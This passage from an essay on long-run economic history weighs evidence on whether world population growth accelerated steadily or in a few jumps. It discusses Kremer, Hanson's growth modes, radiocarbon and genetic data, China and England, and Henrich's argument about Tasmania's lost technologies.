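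The table uses Kremer's figures of four million people for 10,000 BCE and 425 million for 1500, and changes only the population in the year 1.

| Population in the year 1 (millions) | Growth, 10,000 BCE to 1 CE (percent a year) | Growth, 1 to 1500 CE (percent a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 113 (Kremer's figure divided by 1.5) | 0.033 | 0.088 |
| 170 (Kremer's figure) | 0.037 | 0.061 |
| 232 (HYDE's figure) | 0.041 | 0.040 |
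| 255 (Kremer's figure times 1.5) | 0.042 | 0.034 |

Kremer's figure implies that growth clearly accelerated, HYDE's implies no acceleration, and the highest figure implies that growth slowed. An error by a factor of 1.5 in the other direction would almost triple the growth rate.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano raised this sensitivity in the discussion of Garfinkel's review. He thought the real error could easily be larger than 1.5 times, and provisionally accepted that the years from 1 to 1500 provide little evidence about whether growth accelerated. He still believed that it had accelerated over the longer run. If population grew fivefold between the years 1 and 1700, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it by about 13,000, far more than anyone believes. But if it only doubled between 1 and 1500, the same rate would have multiplied it by about 100 over those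 10,000 years, which is plausible.

### Radiocarbon dates as a substitute for counts

Archaeologists can estimate population changes without relying on the atlas by radiocarbon dating charcoal, bone and other organic remains from past settlements. A larger population should leave more of these remains. Each measurement gives a range of possible dates, with a probability for each. Adding up these probabilities for thousands of samples produces a curve that should rise and fall with population. The curve shows relative changes, such as a doubling, but not the number of people.

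Zahid, Robinson and Kelly, in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record* (2016), applied this method to 7,900 dates from Wyoming and Colorado, where people foraged. Between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, the population grew by an average of 0.041 percent a year, with a standard error of 0.003, so it doubled about every 1,700 years. Earlier radiocarbon studies had found similar rates in Australia, in North America as a whole, and in Europe, where people were farming or taking up farming. The researchers concluded that farming had not raised the long-run growth rate and suggested that the global climate or human biology had controlled it.

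At 0.041 percent a year, a population grows about 18-fold in 7,000 years. If its growth rate had been proportional to its size, the rate would also have risen 18-fold. Even with a scale exponent B of 0.25, the rate would have doubled. A constant rate is therefore evidence against the theory, but Wyoming and Colorado are a poor test of it because people could move in and out and ideas could come from elsewhere. The researchers also chose the period in which the curve was clearly exponential. Over the next three thousand years it levelled off and then fell, which did not happen in the data for the whole continent.

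The comparison between foragers and farmers bears more directly on Kremer's figures. In his series, population grows from four million to five million between 10,000 and 5000 BCE, a rate of only 0.0045 percent a year. At the radiocarbon rate, it would have reached about 30 million. If that rate applied to the whole world, Kremer's series would greatly understate growth in those five thousand years and overstate the later acceleration.

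Zahid and colleagues found the same 0.04 percent growth rate in an earlier set of world population estimates by Klein Goldewijk, and treated this as a check on their method. Those estimates don't use radiocarbon, but they come from the same body of published guesses, so the match adds little evidence.

A growth rate as low as 0.04 percent is also hard to maintain. Using death rates from modern hunter-gatherers, the researchers calculated that it requires 4.11 births per woman, and that 4.15 would double it. Something must have kept births and deaths very close for thousands of years, as the Malthusian constraint in Kremer's theory would. The low rate therefore fits that part of the theory, but its constancy doesn't fit the claim that growth speeds up as more people produce more ideas.

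### What the dates may miss

*Decline in seasonal predictability potentially destabilized Classic Maya societies* (2023) states the two assumptions needed to infer population from radiocarbon, that people left datable carbon in proportion to their numbers and that the samples are a random selection of it. Neither assumption is safe, partly because organic material decays, so fewer old remains survive. By the formula that Zahid and colleagues used, material from 13,000 years ago is about 42 percent as likely to survive as material from 6,000 years ago. Without this correction, their growth rate would be about 0.053 percent instead of 0.041. They report that their results are not sensitive to the correction. The difference is small compared with modern growth, but it is more than a quarter of the rate they measured.

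Critics also question what the method counts. *A Bayesian approach for fitting and comparing demographic growth models* (2021) explains that researchers have been vague about what event each date represents. One date might mark a single campfire and another a village that people occupied for generations. Christiano made the related point that farmers may leave much more material per person than foragers, because they build houses, store grain and stay in one place. The method would be most useful for studying the transition to farming, but this difference makes it least reliable there.

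Other archaeological evidence contradicts the finding that farming made no difference. A larger share of young skeletons in cemeteries indicates a higher birth rate. In *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe*, Downey, Bocaege and colleagues (2014) found that both cemeteries and radiocarbon dates showed faster growth after farming arrived, and that the two were correlated. Zahid and colleagues reply that cemeteries reveal birth rates but not death rates. If farmers had more children but also lost more of them, their numbers might not have grown faster for long.

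The disagreement arises partly from the time span each study covers. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* (2023) used 5,263 dates from 1,330 sites in the central Mediterranean. Activity there began to grow about 8,100 years ago, peaked sharply 600 years later, and then declined for about a thousand years. A study of the first few centuries would find that farming produced a boom, while an average over several millennia would include the decline and show slow growth. Zahid and colleagues also found that short-term rates of growth and decline were more than ten times the long-run average.

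These reconstructions don't reliably show how population changed after the year 1, because archaeologists use radiocarbon less systematically for historical periods, for which they have other evidence. In the Mediterranean study, the curve already becomes harder to interpret after about 700 BCE.

### Genetic estimates

Geneticists can estimate past population changes from the variety of mutations in people alive today, but their results conflict. Newberry cites a 2011 study by Gignoux, Henn and Mountain, which found that populations grew five times as fast after the invention of agriculture as during earlier expansions of hunter-gatherers. Zahid and colleagues cite other genetic studies in which the worldwide expansion began before farming.

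These genetic methods usually estimate the effective population size, which is the size of an idealised population with the same genetic diversity. For humans this is on the order of 10,000, far below the number of people who were alive. The effective size can also fall while the real population rises. If farmers replace a distantly related group of foragers, the land may support more people than before, but the foragers' genetic diversity is lost. A reader of Garfinkel's review explained this to him and noted that ancient DNA shows many such replacements. Garfinkel had hoped to use the genetic data as a rough guide to growth, but he agreed that they probably could not provide one.

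### The Chinese counts

China has the best written evidence for a large population over two thousand years. Han dynasty officials registered nearly 60 million people in 2 CE, and early Ming officials registered about the same number in 1393. They registered people largely to tax them and make them do labour service, which gave people a reason to avoid registration. The totals therefore depend on how well the state could register people as well as on how many people there were. Guinnane cites the historian Kent Deng, who argued that McEvedy and Jones neglected usable Chinese sources. Even in the 1970s, according to Garfinkel, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15 percent.

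In the atlas, China's population falls from 115 million in 1200 to 86 million in 1300, after the Mongol conquests, and from 160 million in 1600 to 140 million in 1650, after the fall of the Ming. The first decline averages about 0.3 percent a year, several times the long-run rate of growth. Swings this large make it hard to detect a gradual rise in the growth rate, even if the counts are accurate.

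A later acceleration in China's population growth is easier to see. Growth from 60 million in 2 CE to 160 million in 1600 averages about 0.06 percent a year. The official count of about 430 million in 1850 implies 0.4 percent a year from 1600. Growth therefore sped up well before China industrialised, but part of the increase was a recovery from the Ming collapse, and American crops also spread during this period.

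Christiano considered the Chinese series the only one that could provide evidence on its own. He thought it was compatible with continuous acceleration, allowing for random swings. Garfinkel read the better-documented data as weak evidence against a hyperbolic trend. With so much variation from century to century, the series can't rule out either view.

### Small errors and small differences

Kremer responded to doubts about the oldest figures by arguing that prehistoric growth was too slow for even a large proportional error to matter. He also tested whether his regression's errors were larger in early periods and found no sign of this. The test can't show that the early figures are accurate, because any plausible prehistoric growth rate is close to zero and therefore close to his regression line.

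Errors in the early population figures matter little when comparing growth in prehistory with growth in modern times, but they can undermine comparisons within the farming era, when growth rates differed very little. If the population estimate for the year 1 is off by a factor of 1.5, the average annual growth rate over the next fifteen centuries changes by 0.027 percentage points. That is trivial beside the 2 percent growth of the 1960s, but it is larger than the increase in the growth rate in Kremer's series between the ten thousand years before the year 1 and the fifteen centuries after it.

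Error ranges can show which accelerations are reliable. The table below combines the high and low ends of HYDE's ranges to find the slowest and fastest growth they allow. For 10,000 BCE, it uses the published range of 1 to 20 million because HYDE's own lower limit is close to zero. For the earliest period, it uses an extremely generous upper bound on growth, from two people in 200,000 BCE to 20 million by 10,000 BCE.

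| Period | Slowest growth (percent a year) | HYDE's central figures | Fastest growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000–10,000 BCE | – | – | 0.008 |
| 10,000 BCE–1 CE | 0.011 | 0.040 | 0.060 |
| 1–1700 | 0.005 | 0.055 | 0.15 |
| 1700–1900 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| 1900–2000 | 1.26 | 1.31 | 1.37 |

Average growth was faster after 10,000 BCE than before. Even the two-person assumption gives a lower rate for the earlier period than the slowest growth in the next one. The growth rate rose again after 1700 and again in the twentieth century. None of these increases depends on the disputed figure for the year 1.

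The first increase is less informative than it looks because the earlier growth rate is an average over 190,000 years, which can hide periods of faster growth and decline. Zahid and colleagues point out that growth of 0.04 percent a year, traced back from a billion people in 1800, would leave only a few people about 50,000 years ago, so that rate can't have continued without interruption through prehistory. But the population may have grown just as quickly in good periods and then lost the gains in ice ages and other disasters. In that case, growth increased after 10,000 BCE partly because a more stable climate led to fewer collapses, and not only because people invented things faster.

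It is unknown whether population growth sped up or slowed down between 10,000 BCE and 1700. Given HYDE's central figures for those two dates, a population of 58 million in the year 1 would mean that growth was about five times as fast after that year as before it, whereas 406 million would mean that it was half as fast.

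## Steady acceleration or a few jumps

Early population figures are so uncertain that the record could reflect either one process that accelerated all along or long periods of steady growth separated by a few sudden changes. The economist Robin Hanson proposed the best-known model of the second kind, with separate eras of foraging, farming and industry. The two descriptions are hard to tell apart after 1500. Several models of a sudden change still rely on larger populations having more ideas.

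### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) started from De Long's preferred output series but replaced the oldest population figures with newer estimates of about 10,000 people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BCE. He then modelled world output as the sum of several parts, each growing at its own constant rate.

A sum of this kind can look flat for a long time and then grow quickly. Suppose one part of the economy produces 1,000 units and never grows, while another produces 1 unit and doubles every century. Total output is 1,032 after five centuries, 2,024 after ten and 33,768 after fifteen. The second part grows at the same rate throughout, but it has little effect on the total until it is large.

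In a second version, which Hanson prefers, an extra constant, a, determines how suddenly a new part (y) takes over from an old one (x):

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a is 1, this is the simple sum. Higher values of a make the change sharper, and values near 0 make it very slow.

| Mode | Doubling time, simple sum | Largest part from | Doubling time, second version | Largest part from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
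| Foraging | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The fitted value of a is 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry. Hanson attributes the difference to farmers and hunters competing for the same land and labour, so that one way of life replaced the other. Better farming, he argues, instead freed workers for industry, and industrial technology improved farming.

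In the second version, farming grew about 250 times as fast as foraging, and industry about 140 times as fast as farming. Hanson also counted an earlier mode, the growth of the largest animal brains, and foraging grew about 150 times as fast as that. If the next mode speeds growth up by one of these three factors, world output will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Two of his sample dates for the change, 1976 and 1996, had already passed, and the others ranged from 2067 to 2120.

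The narrow range of doubling times is less impressive than it looks because it relies on three ratios, one of which compares brains with economies. The simple sum gives doubling times from about 18 days to four years.

### How well the modes fit

Both versions differ from the output series by less than 2 percent on average, compared with 10 percent for the best hyperbola. But they have eight adjustable constants, far more than a simple hyperbola. The data are also too uncertain to justify such a close fit, which may arise partly because McEvedy and Jones often filled gaps by assuming steady growth.

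Hanson's best evidence is a test that used only data up to 1900. The simple sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the next century, and it grew 37-fold. His preferred version predicted only 22-fold growth, because it put the shift to industry about forty years too late.

Three exponentials added together fit the record visibly worse than four. Hanson needed the extra mode, which doubles every 58 years, to describe the gradual change from farming to industry, but he found it hard to interpret. His second version removes this mode by spreading the change over more than five centuries. With his fitted constants, growth is about 0.1 percent a year in 1500, 0.5 percent in 1700, 1.1 percent in 1800, 2.5 percent in 1900 and 5.5 percent in 2020. On a graph of the last five hundred years, this would look much like hyperbolic growth. Hanson's model differs from the hyperbolic one mainly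 before 1500, when its farming output doubles every 909 years whatever the population, and in the future, when its growth rate levels off at about 11 percent.

The recent slowdown is a problem for both views. *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Hanson's later popular summary, said that output was doubling about every 15 years and that the doubling time was slowly falling towards six years. But by Roodman's figures, output took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019.

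Roodman also points out that, taken literally, the simple sum implies that every mode already existed among our ape-like ancestors. Two million years ago, a farming economy that doubled every 860 years would have been more than 10^690 times too small to support one person. The sum therefore describes the record but doesn't explain why new modes appear when they do.

### Population as the trigger

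Hanson suggests that a new mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. Alternatively, the chance of discovering one may be proportional to the size of the economy. Either way, a larger population brings the next jump closer, even if it doesn't affect growth between jumps.

A rough calculation is consistent with the second idea. If population grew steadily between Hanson's early estimates, humans and their ancestors lived about 1.4 trillion person-years before farming became dominant. By Kremer's figures, people lived about 0.7 trillion more between then and 1750. The first era was far longer, but people had a similar number of chances to discover something in each. The similarity may be a coincidence, because there are only two discoveries to compare and the figures are so uncertain.

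*Population, Technology, and Growth* (Galor and Weil, 1997) gives a more detailed mechanism. In its model, parents choose between having more children and having fewer, better-educated ones. When farming methods stay the same, children learn what they need by watching their parents, so schooling isn't worth having fewer children. When methods change quickly, the parents' knowledge goes out of date and educated children cope better. Parents therefore educate their children only if technology improves faster than a certain rate.

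That rate of improvement depends on both education and population:

g = g(e, L)

Here g is the proportional improvement in technology from one generation to the next, e is the average level of education and L is population. Increasing either e or L raises g, but each further increase raises it by less.

With a small population, technology improves too slowly to make schooling worthwhile. Even if one generation were educated, its descendants would stop paying for school. With a medium-sized population, two outcomes are stable. An uneducated society progresses too slowly to make schooling worthwhile, but a society that is already educated progresses fast enough to keep it worthwhile. Once the population is large enough, the slow outcome disappears, because even uneducated people improve technology fast enough to make schooling worthwhile. Education then speeds up progress, which makes education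 more valuable.

In this model, a rising population first increases the growth rate gradually and then triggers a jump. Before the jump, growth rises less than in proportion to population because each additional person adds less to progress than the one before. This fits the weak relationship between population and growth in the pre-1700 figures better than Kremer's simple model does.

The evidence on schooling fits the timing less well. Galor and Weil cite estimates that average schooling in England and Wales rose from 2.3 years for people born in 1801–1805 to 5.2 years for those born in 1852–1856 and 9.1 for those born around 1900. Because most of the increase came after the Industrial Revolution had begun, education may explain why growth continued but is a weaker explanation of why it started.

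Charles Jones's *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (2001) adds institutions. Roodman considers it the most ambitious attempt to match a model of this kind to historical data, since it uses population and income figures from 25,000 BCE onwards. In Jones's model, a larger population has more ideas, and people put more effort into invention when inventors receive a larger share of output, for example because property rights improve. In his simulation, the increase in that share is arguably the most important single cause of modern growth, and without it the take-off comes later.

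The research equation shows why institutions could produce a jump. If the share of people who work on inventions rises from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, research effort increases tenfold. World population took about 1,900 years to grow tenfold after the year 1, but a change in institutions might raise research effort that much in a century or two. Nobody recorded what share of output inventors received in 1500, so estimates of this effect depend heavily on the model.

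*A Pomeranzian Growth Theory of the Great Divergence* (2021) places the models of Jones and of Galor and Weil among those in which an industrial revolution eventually had to happen. In a model by Robert Lucas, by contrast, the economy leaves stagnation only if something outside the model speeds up the accumulation of skills. A jump of that kind would not be evidence that more people have more ideas.

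### When growth changed in England

England has much better records than the world as a whole. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, used wages and population to estimate England's productivity from 1250 to 1870. With fixed land and unchanged technology, wages should rise when population falls and fall when it recovers, as happened after the Black Death. By 1630, both wages and population were almost exactly at their 1300 levels, so productivity had hardly changed. During the rest of the seventeenth century, wages and population rose together, which requires better technology or institutions.

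"When Did Growth Begin?" estimates that productivity growth in England was zero before 1600, about 2 percent per decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5 percent per decade from 1810 to 1860. Much of the faster output growth during the Industrial Revolution came from the declining importance of land, as steam power replaced energy from crops, animals and wood.

These results fit poorly with strict proportionality between population and growth. In Kremer's series, population growth between the years 1 and 1500, combined with a land share of one third, implies that technology improved by about 0.2 percent per decade. Bouscasse and colleagues can't rule out a rate that slow for medieval England. But an increase from 0.2 to 2 percent is tenfold, and world population grew by less than a third between 1500 and 1600. Something other than the number of people must have changed in England, even if it was only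 the speed at which ideas arrived from elsewhere. Bouscasse and colleagues include the Reformation, printing and the growth of trade among the possible causes.

But the estimates don't show that the change was sudden. Bouscasse and colleagues explained in a 2022 presentation that their method allows average productivity growth to change only twice, once in 1760 and once at a date chosen from the data, so a gradual acceleration would also appear as two steps.

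World population figures may have the opposite bias and make a jump look gradual. Bouscasse and colleagues found that before industrialisation, England's population took more than a century to recover half of its losses from a plague. If population elsewhere adjusted as slowly, it would have taken several centuries to rise after a sudden improvement in technology.

Some researchers deny that the Industrial Revolution changed the trend. *Explaining the Mechanism of Growth in the Past Two Million Years* (2017) compares Maddison's population and output figures since the year 1 with hyperbolas and finds no sudden take-off. But Maddison gives few figures for the years before 1500, so almost any slowly rising curve would pass near them. *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years* (2015) plots 1 divided by population over a longer period and finds two different straight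 lines, so even a hyperbolic description of growth needs a break.

### The debate over jumps

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel concluded that a one-off change around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as a long hyperbolic trend. He considers Hanson's three exponentials the neatest alternative to the hyperbola, but thinks it more likely that growth in each earlier era was irregular and could not exceed some rough limit. The limit would have been lower for foragers than for farmers, because foragers couldn't accumulate draft animals and buildings, and higher still once people had fossil fuels.

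Paul Christiano objected that three exponentials have many more adjustable constants than Roodman's model, so they should fit much better even if they are wrong, but he said they fit the record after 1500 "terribly". The growth rate of world output rose in several stages between 1700 and 1970, whereas a single switch between two constant rates would have produced one rise. He also thought that people take the three eras seriously mainly because of the traditional story of two revolutions, which is no more reliable than the population figures that Garfinkel rejects.

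Garfinkel replied that a change lasting a few centuries need not look like a sum of exponentials, especially since industry spread unevenly across the world. This is a fair defence of the general idea, but it makes the idea harder to test. If growth can follow any path during the change, data from 1500 to 1950 can't count against the idea, so any test must rely on earlier centuries, for which the figures are worst.

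Garfinkel therefore relied partly on how different premodern economies were from modern ones. Most people farmed, and energy came mainly from plants and animals. Transport was slow, few people had any schooling, and hardly anyone did organised research. Christiano answered that a long list of causes makes a jump less likely, because separate causes would normally change at different times and produce a gradual acceleration, unless something made them change together.

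Economic historians offer such reasons. In Robert Allen's account, as Garfinkel summarises it, growing trade raised English wages, and high wages and cheap coal together made labour-saving machines worth inventing. Manufacturing and trade also encouraged literacy, which helped people develop the machines further. Garfinkel finds such accounts plausible but admits that they never fully explain the change.

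He also pointed out that Britain produced a very large share of the key inventions of the Industrial Revolution, while China, with about thirty times as many people, made little technological progress in the same period. This would be surprising if the number of people were the main cause. Christiano thought that world growth could seem to jump when a small region that was growing faster than the rest became a large part of the world economy, even if the region itself had accelerated smoothly. Anton Howes, a historian of the Industrial Revolution, similarly argued that a remarkable improvement in manufacturing in 1300 would hardly have changed total output, because most of the economy was agricultural.

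Christiano found a jump more convincing for the start of farming. Total food is what people find plus what they grow. Wild food can't increase much, so growth in the total could rise quickly once crops made up a large part of the diet. He knew of no equally simple account of the Industrial Revolution.

Roodman took a position between them. Garfinkel accepted Roodman's objection that rejecting a B of 1 does not rule out a B between 0 and 1. Garfinkel had often tested B = 1 because the radiocarbon graphs are too rough to distinguish exponential growth from weaker forms of acceleration.

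But Roodman also granted that growth may come in episodes, partly because his model had underestimated nineteenth-century output. He gave significant weight to the possibility that all the episodes are in the past. He still objected that he had seen no simple theory of jumps, by which he meant a set of equations in which the present state of the economy determines what happens next. Galor and Weil's model has such equations, but they are far more complicated than his.

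In a similar discussion in 2022 under his essay *Phase transitions and AGI*, Ege Erdil argued that a hyperbola can't explain two centuries of nearly steady growth in income per person in Britain and the United States. Christiano replied that British income had grown more than twice as fast in the twentieth century as in the nineteenth. He also cited estimates that Britain's total output grew by 0.6 percent a year between 1476 and 1781, already very fast for an agricultural society. Erdil, who had dated the start of the change in growth to the early seventeenth century, conceded that these figures favoured a smoother model and left the picture less clear than he had thought.

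Christiano proposed a fair test of the two kinds of model, in which each is fitted to the data up to a given date and used to predict the next hundred years, and this is repeated for each century. He expected Roodman's model to predict better, and Erdil thought it might. When Christiano had tried mixtures of exponentials himself, they had needed different constants for every population and had predicted badly. But he complained that no supporter of such mixtures had specified a model precisely enough to test without hindsight. Erdil sketched one with five constants. No one seems to have published a comparison of this kind for world output, so which shape one prefers depends partly on the relative weight one gives to simplicity and economic history.

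### What a few jumps would imply

If growth was exponential within each era, Kremer's simple model is wrong about most of history. World population increased about 60-fold between 4000 BCE and 1500 in his series. The growth rate should also have risen 60-fold under his simple model, but in Hanson's model it stayed nearly the same. That would mean either that the additional people found few additional ideas or that ideas became harder to find about as fast as population grew. The slope of Kremer's regression would then not measure what an additional billion people contribute.

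The claim that people produce ideas could still be true, because more people could make a rare breakthrough more likely, as Hanson suggests, or make education worthwhile, as in Galor and Weil's model. But world history would then provide only two useful observations, the shift to farming and the shift to industry, and both have plausible explanations that don't involve population size.

The choice of model matters less for whether growth could accelerate again. In Hanson's preferred version, the growth rate rose about 250-fold between foraging and farming, while output rose about 480-fold. Between farming and industry, the growth rate rose about 140-fold and output about 190-fold. Both changes correspond to a B of about 0.9, so over a long enough period the steps roughly follow a hyperbola. Roodman notes that if such steps continued, each new mode would arrive sooner than the last and the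 series would reach infinity at a finite date, even though growth within each mode is exponential.

Hanson doubted that the series could continue for long before reaching physical limits, but he thought one more jump within a century was likely. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel reasoned that two past jumps should put the odds of at least one more above 50 percent, though below the odds implied by extrapolating a hyperbola. His estimate doesn't specify when the jump would happen, and it relies on treating two very different events as examples of the same thing.

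## Evidence from isolated societies and from experiments

Comparing separate groups can help isolate the effect of population, which world history alone can't do. If people produce ideas, the larger of two isolated societies should advance faster. By 1500, the world's long-separated landmasses ranked in the same order by technology as by size. But there were only five, and they differed in crops and climate as well as in population. Studies of smaller societies find a link between population and technology among farmers but rarely among hunter-gatherers. Laboratory experiments on the effect of group size have produced conflicting results.

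### Five landmasses separated by the sea

Around 10,000 BCE, melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, which lies near Tasmania. Hardly any technology could pass between these regions until Columbus's voyage. Kremer treats this isolation as a natural experiment. If the five regions started with similar technology and with populations in proportion to their land, the largest region had the most potential inventors and should have progressed fastest. If population has no effect on technology, land area shouldn't matter.

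In 1500, among regions that had been isolated from one another, those with more land had more advanced technology. The Old World ranked first, followed by the Americas, which had farming, cities and the calendars of the Aztecs and Maya. Mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers who had boomerangs, spear-throwers and polished stone tools, and Tasmanians lacked all three. The people of Flinders Island, which Kremer puts at about 680 square kilometres, had died out some 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. Four inhabited regions can be ranked in 24 ways, so the chance that technology would match land area by luck is 1 in 24. With Flinders Island included, the chance is 1 in 120.

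Population density, which Kremer uses to measure technology, follows a similar but less regular pattern. The last column of the table shows the densities that his simple model produces.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | Population around 1500 (millions) | People per km² | People per km² in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84.0 | 407 | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38.4 | 14 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
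| Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.0012–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.00068 | 0 | 0 | – |

Tasmania may have been more densely populated than Australia, which would make it an exception to the ranking. Kremer replies that more than half of Australia is desert, so Tasmania probably had fewer people per square kilometer of land of the same quality.

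To calculate the model's densities, Kremer gave every region the same starting density in 10,000 BCE, 0.031 people per square kilometre. In strictly hyperbolic growth, 1 divided by population falls by the same amount each year, and this amount is the same in every region if they all share the same research equation. The Old World starts with 2.6 million people. To reach 407 million by 1500, its growth rate must rise by 3.35 percentage points for every additional billion people. The Americas start with 1.2 million and, with the same increase per billion, reach only 2.2 million, less than a sixth of the 14 million in Kremer's table, which is itself a low estimate. The model correctly predicts that the populations of Australia and Tasmania would hardly change.

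The required rate of 3.35 points is also more than six times the 0.524 points that Kremer estimated from world history. At 0.524, the Old World would have grown from 2.6 million people to only about 3.1 million by 1500. At 3.35, its population would have been growing by 1.4 percent a year in 1500 and reached infinity about 73 years later. World population grew by about 0.25 percent a year in the sixteenth century, so neither rate fits both the isolated regions and world history.

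Kremer suggests several reasons for the mismatch. If the world was a single unit with ten million people in 10,000 BCE, instead of four million, the required rate would be only 0.85. With that starting population and sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region, the model would give the Americas about 0.2 people per square kilometre. The simple research equation may also be wrong. The economist David Romer pointed out to Kremer that returns to past ideas above 1 and returns to people below 1 could match the American figure, but those values conflict with modern data.

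A smaller scale exponent also improves the fit. If B is 0.5 instead of 1, the same calculation gives the Americas 0.22 people per square kilometre, much closer to the actual 0.36. It gives Australia 0.059, about twice the actual figure, which deserts might explain. Like the pre-1700 population figures, the natural experiment therefore fits a moderate acceleration better than a strictly hyperbolic one. But it has too few regions, and their starting populations are too uncertain, to determine the exponent.

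### Crops, climate and the shape of continents

The regions also differed in ways that could explain the ranking without any effect of population on ideas. In *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), Jared Diamond argued that farming started early where wild plants and animals could be domesticated, and that early farmers could support specialists who developed writing, science and cities. Eurasia had many such species. It also stretches from east to west, so crops could spread through similar climates, whereas crops in the Americas had to cross very different climates. A large continent is likely to contain more useful species than a small one, so a larger land area could have helped technology advance even if the number of inventors made no difference.

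Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, find that the number of domesticable species native to a region predicts how early its people took up farming, and that early farming predicts a denser population in 1500. The number of species varies mostly between world regions, which Kremer compares. But early farming also gave a region a larger population for thousands of years, so having more domesticable species may have sped up technological progress partly by increasing the number of inventors.

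Population density is an imperfect measure of technology because it also depends on climate and terrain. *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture* (Dow and Reed, 2008) cites a study of 167 societies in which rainfall, frost, the slope of the land and the diversity of habitats predicted the population density of hunter-gatherers. Australia's low density may therefore reflect its deserts more than its technology. The paper also notes that scholars have often estimated prehistoric world population by multiplying the inhabited area by the density of modern hunter-gatherers. If so, the common starting density in Kremer's calculation is an assumption about how foragers live, and much of the early growth in world population reflects people moving into empty land.

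In Dow and Reed's own theory, a better climate first increases population. Foragers then start to use foods they had ignored, and over generations they get better at obtaining them. More people lead to better technology in this account, but a change in climate sets off each advance, and without one progress eventually stops. Dow and Reed find that regional populations often stayed level for millennia before farming, which fits their theory better than one in which technology and population slowly raise each other.

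Britain depended on contact with a larger population elsewhere for farming and metalworking. The sea separated it from Europe around 5500 BCE. Immigrants brought farming around 4000 BCE, and later immigrants brought metalworking around 2300 BCE. Britain's history does not show that Europe and Asia had these ideas because they had more people.

The comparison between Tasmania and mainland Australia avoids several of these problems. People in both places lived by hunting and gathering, a land bridge once connected the two places, and they are only 200 kilometres apart. Tasmania has therefore become the main test case for the effect of population on technology.

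### Lost skills in Tasmania

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, argues that Tasmanians lost technology because there were too few of them. When Europeans arrived, the island had about 4,000 people, with a toolkit of about 24 items. Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including nets, barbed spears and sewn bark canoes. Tasmanians had once made bone tools. At one site, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool from 7,000 years ago, and fifteen for every bone tool from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared around 3,500 years ago.

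Henrich's explanation concerns how people learn. Suppose that everyone tries to copy the most skilled person, such as the best net-maker. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few are better through luck or experiment, and the next generation copies the best of those. A larger group makes more copies, so it is more likely to produce one that improves on the original. The change in average skill from one generation to the next is:

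change in skill = −m + v·(0.577 + ln N)

Here N is the number of people whom learners can copy, m measures how far a typical copy falls short of the original, and v measures how much copies vary. The first term lowers skill and the second raises it, and they balance at one value of N:

N* = e^(m/v − 0.577)

A skill improves when the number of learners is above this threshold and decays when it is below. The threshold is about 1,700 people for a hard skill, with m eight times as large as v, and about 230 for an easier skill with a ratio of six. If the pool of learners shrinks from 4,000 to 1,000, people gradually lose the hard skill but keep improving the easy one. Henrich finds this pattern in Tasmania, where stone tools became somewhat finer while bone tools disappeared. He estimates that only about 800 Tasmanians were available to learn a given skill, after excluding children, older people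 and one sex.

Population has a weaker effect in Henrich's model than in Kremer's. Each doubling of N adds the same amount to the change in skill, much as in Lee's model of 1988. Henrich's model also allows technology to decline. Kremer accepts that a small society may forget faster than it invents, but considers this unimportant for the world as a whole.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues make the strongest criticism of the Tasmanian evidence in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016). They argue that bone points are the only artefacts Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough stone. Henrich's model predicts that the hardest skills disappear first, but Tasmanians went on making baskets, bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which were harder to make than bone points.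 Tasmanians may never have had many of the other items that Henrich lists as lost.

Fishing is another disputed loss. Fish bones disappear from Tasmanian sites around 3,800 years ago, and Europeans later found that the islanders refused to eat fish. A textbook summary from Thames & Hudson attributes the change to the environment, with hunters giving up lean fish for seals, birds and land animals. Henrich mentions a proposal that Tasmanians never fished and that the bones came from the stomachs of seals. He replies to environmental explanations by pointing to Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, which is colder than Tasmania but has similar wildlife. Its people used fishing nets, barbed spears, bows and sewn clothing. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and in contact with larger groups to the north.

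That comparison makes it unlikely that a cold climate alone made such tools useless, but it can't separate the effect of population size from the effect of contact with other groups. Unlike the isolated Tasmanians, a small group that trades with its neighbours can relearn a lost skill from them, even if few of its own members are good at it.

Critics also doubt that people learn in the way Henrich assumes. Vaesen and colleagues cite studies of small societies in which children learn mainly from their parents. In their simulations, population size has no effect on skill if everyone copies only a parent, or if everyone copies the most common behaviour. In Henrich's model, if people copy the best performer only some of the time and a parent otherwise, skill changes more slowly but the threshold stays the same. Population still matters as long as some learners seek out the best performer. Henrich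 calls a skill complex if it is hard to copy. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, instead defined complexity by how much the parts of a tool depend on one another, and found that population had a much smaller effect.

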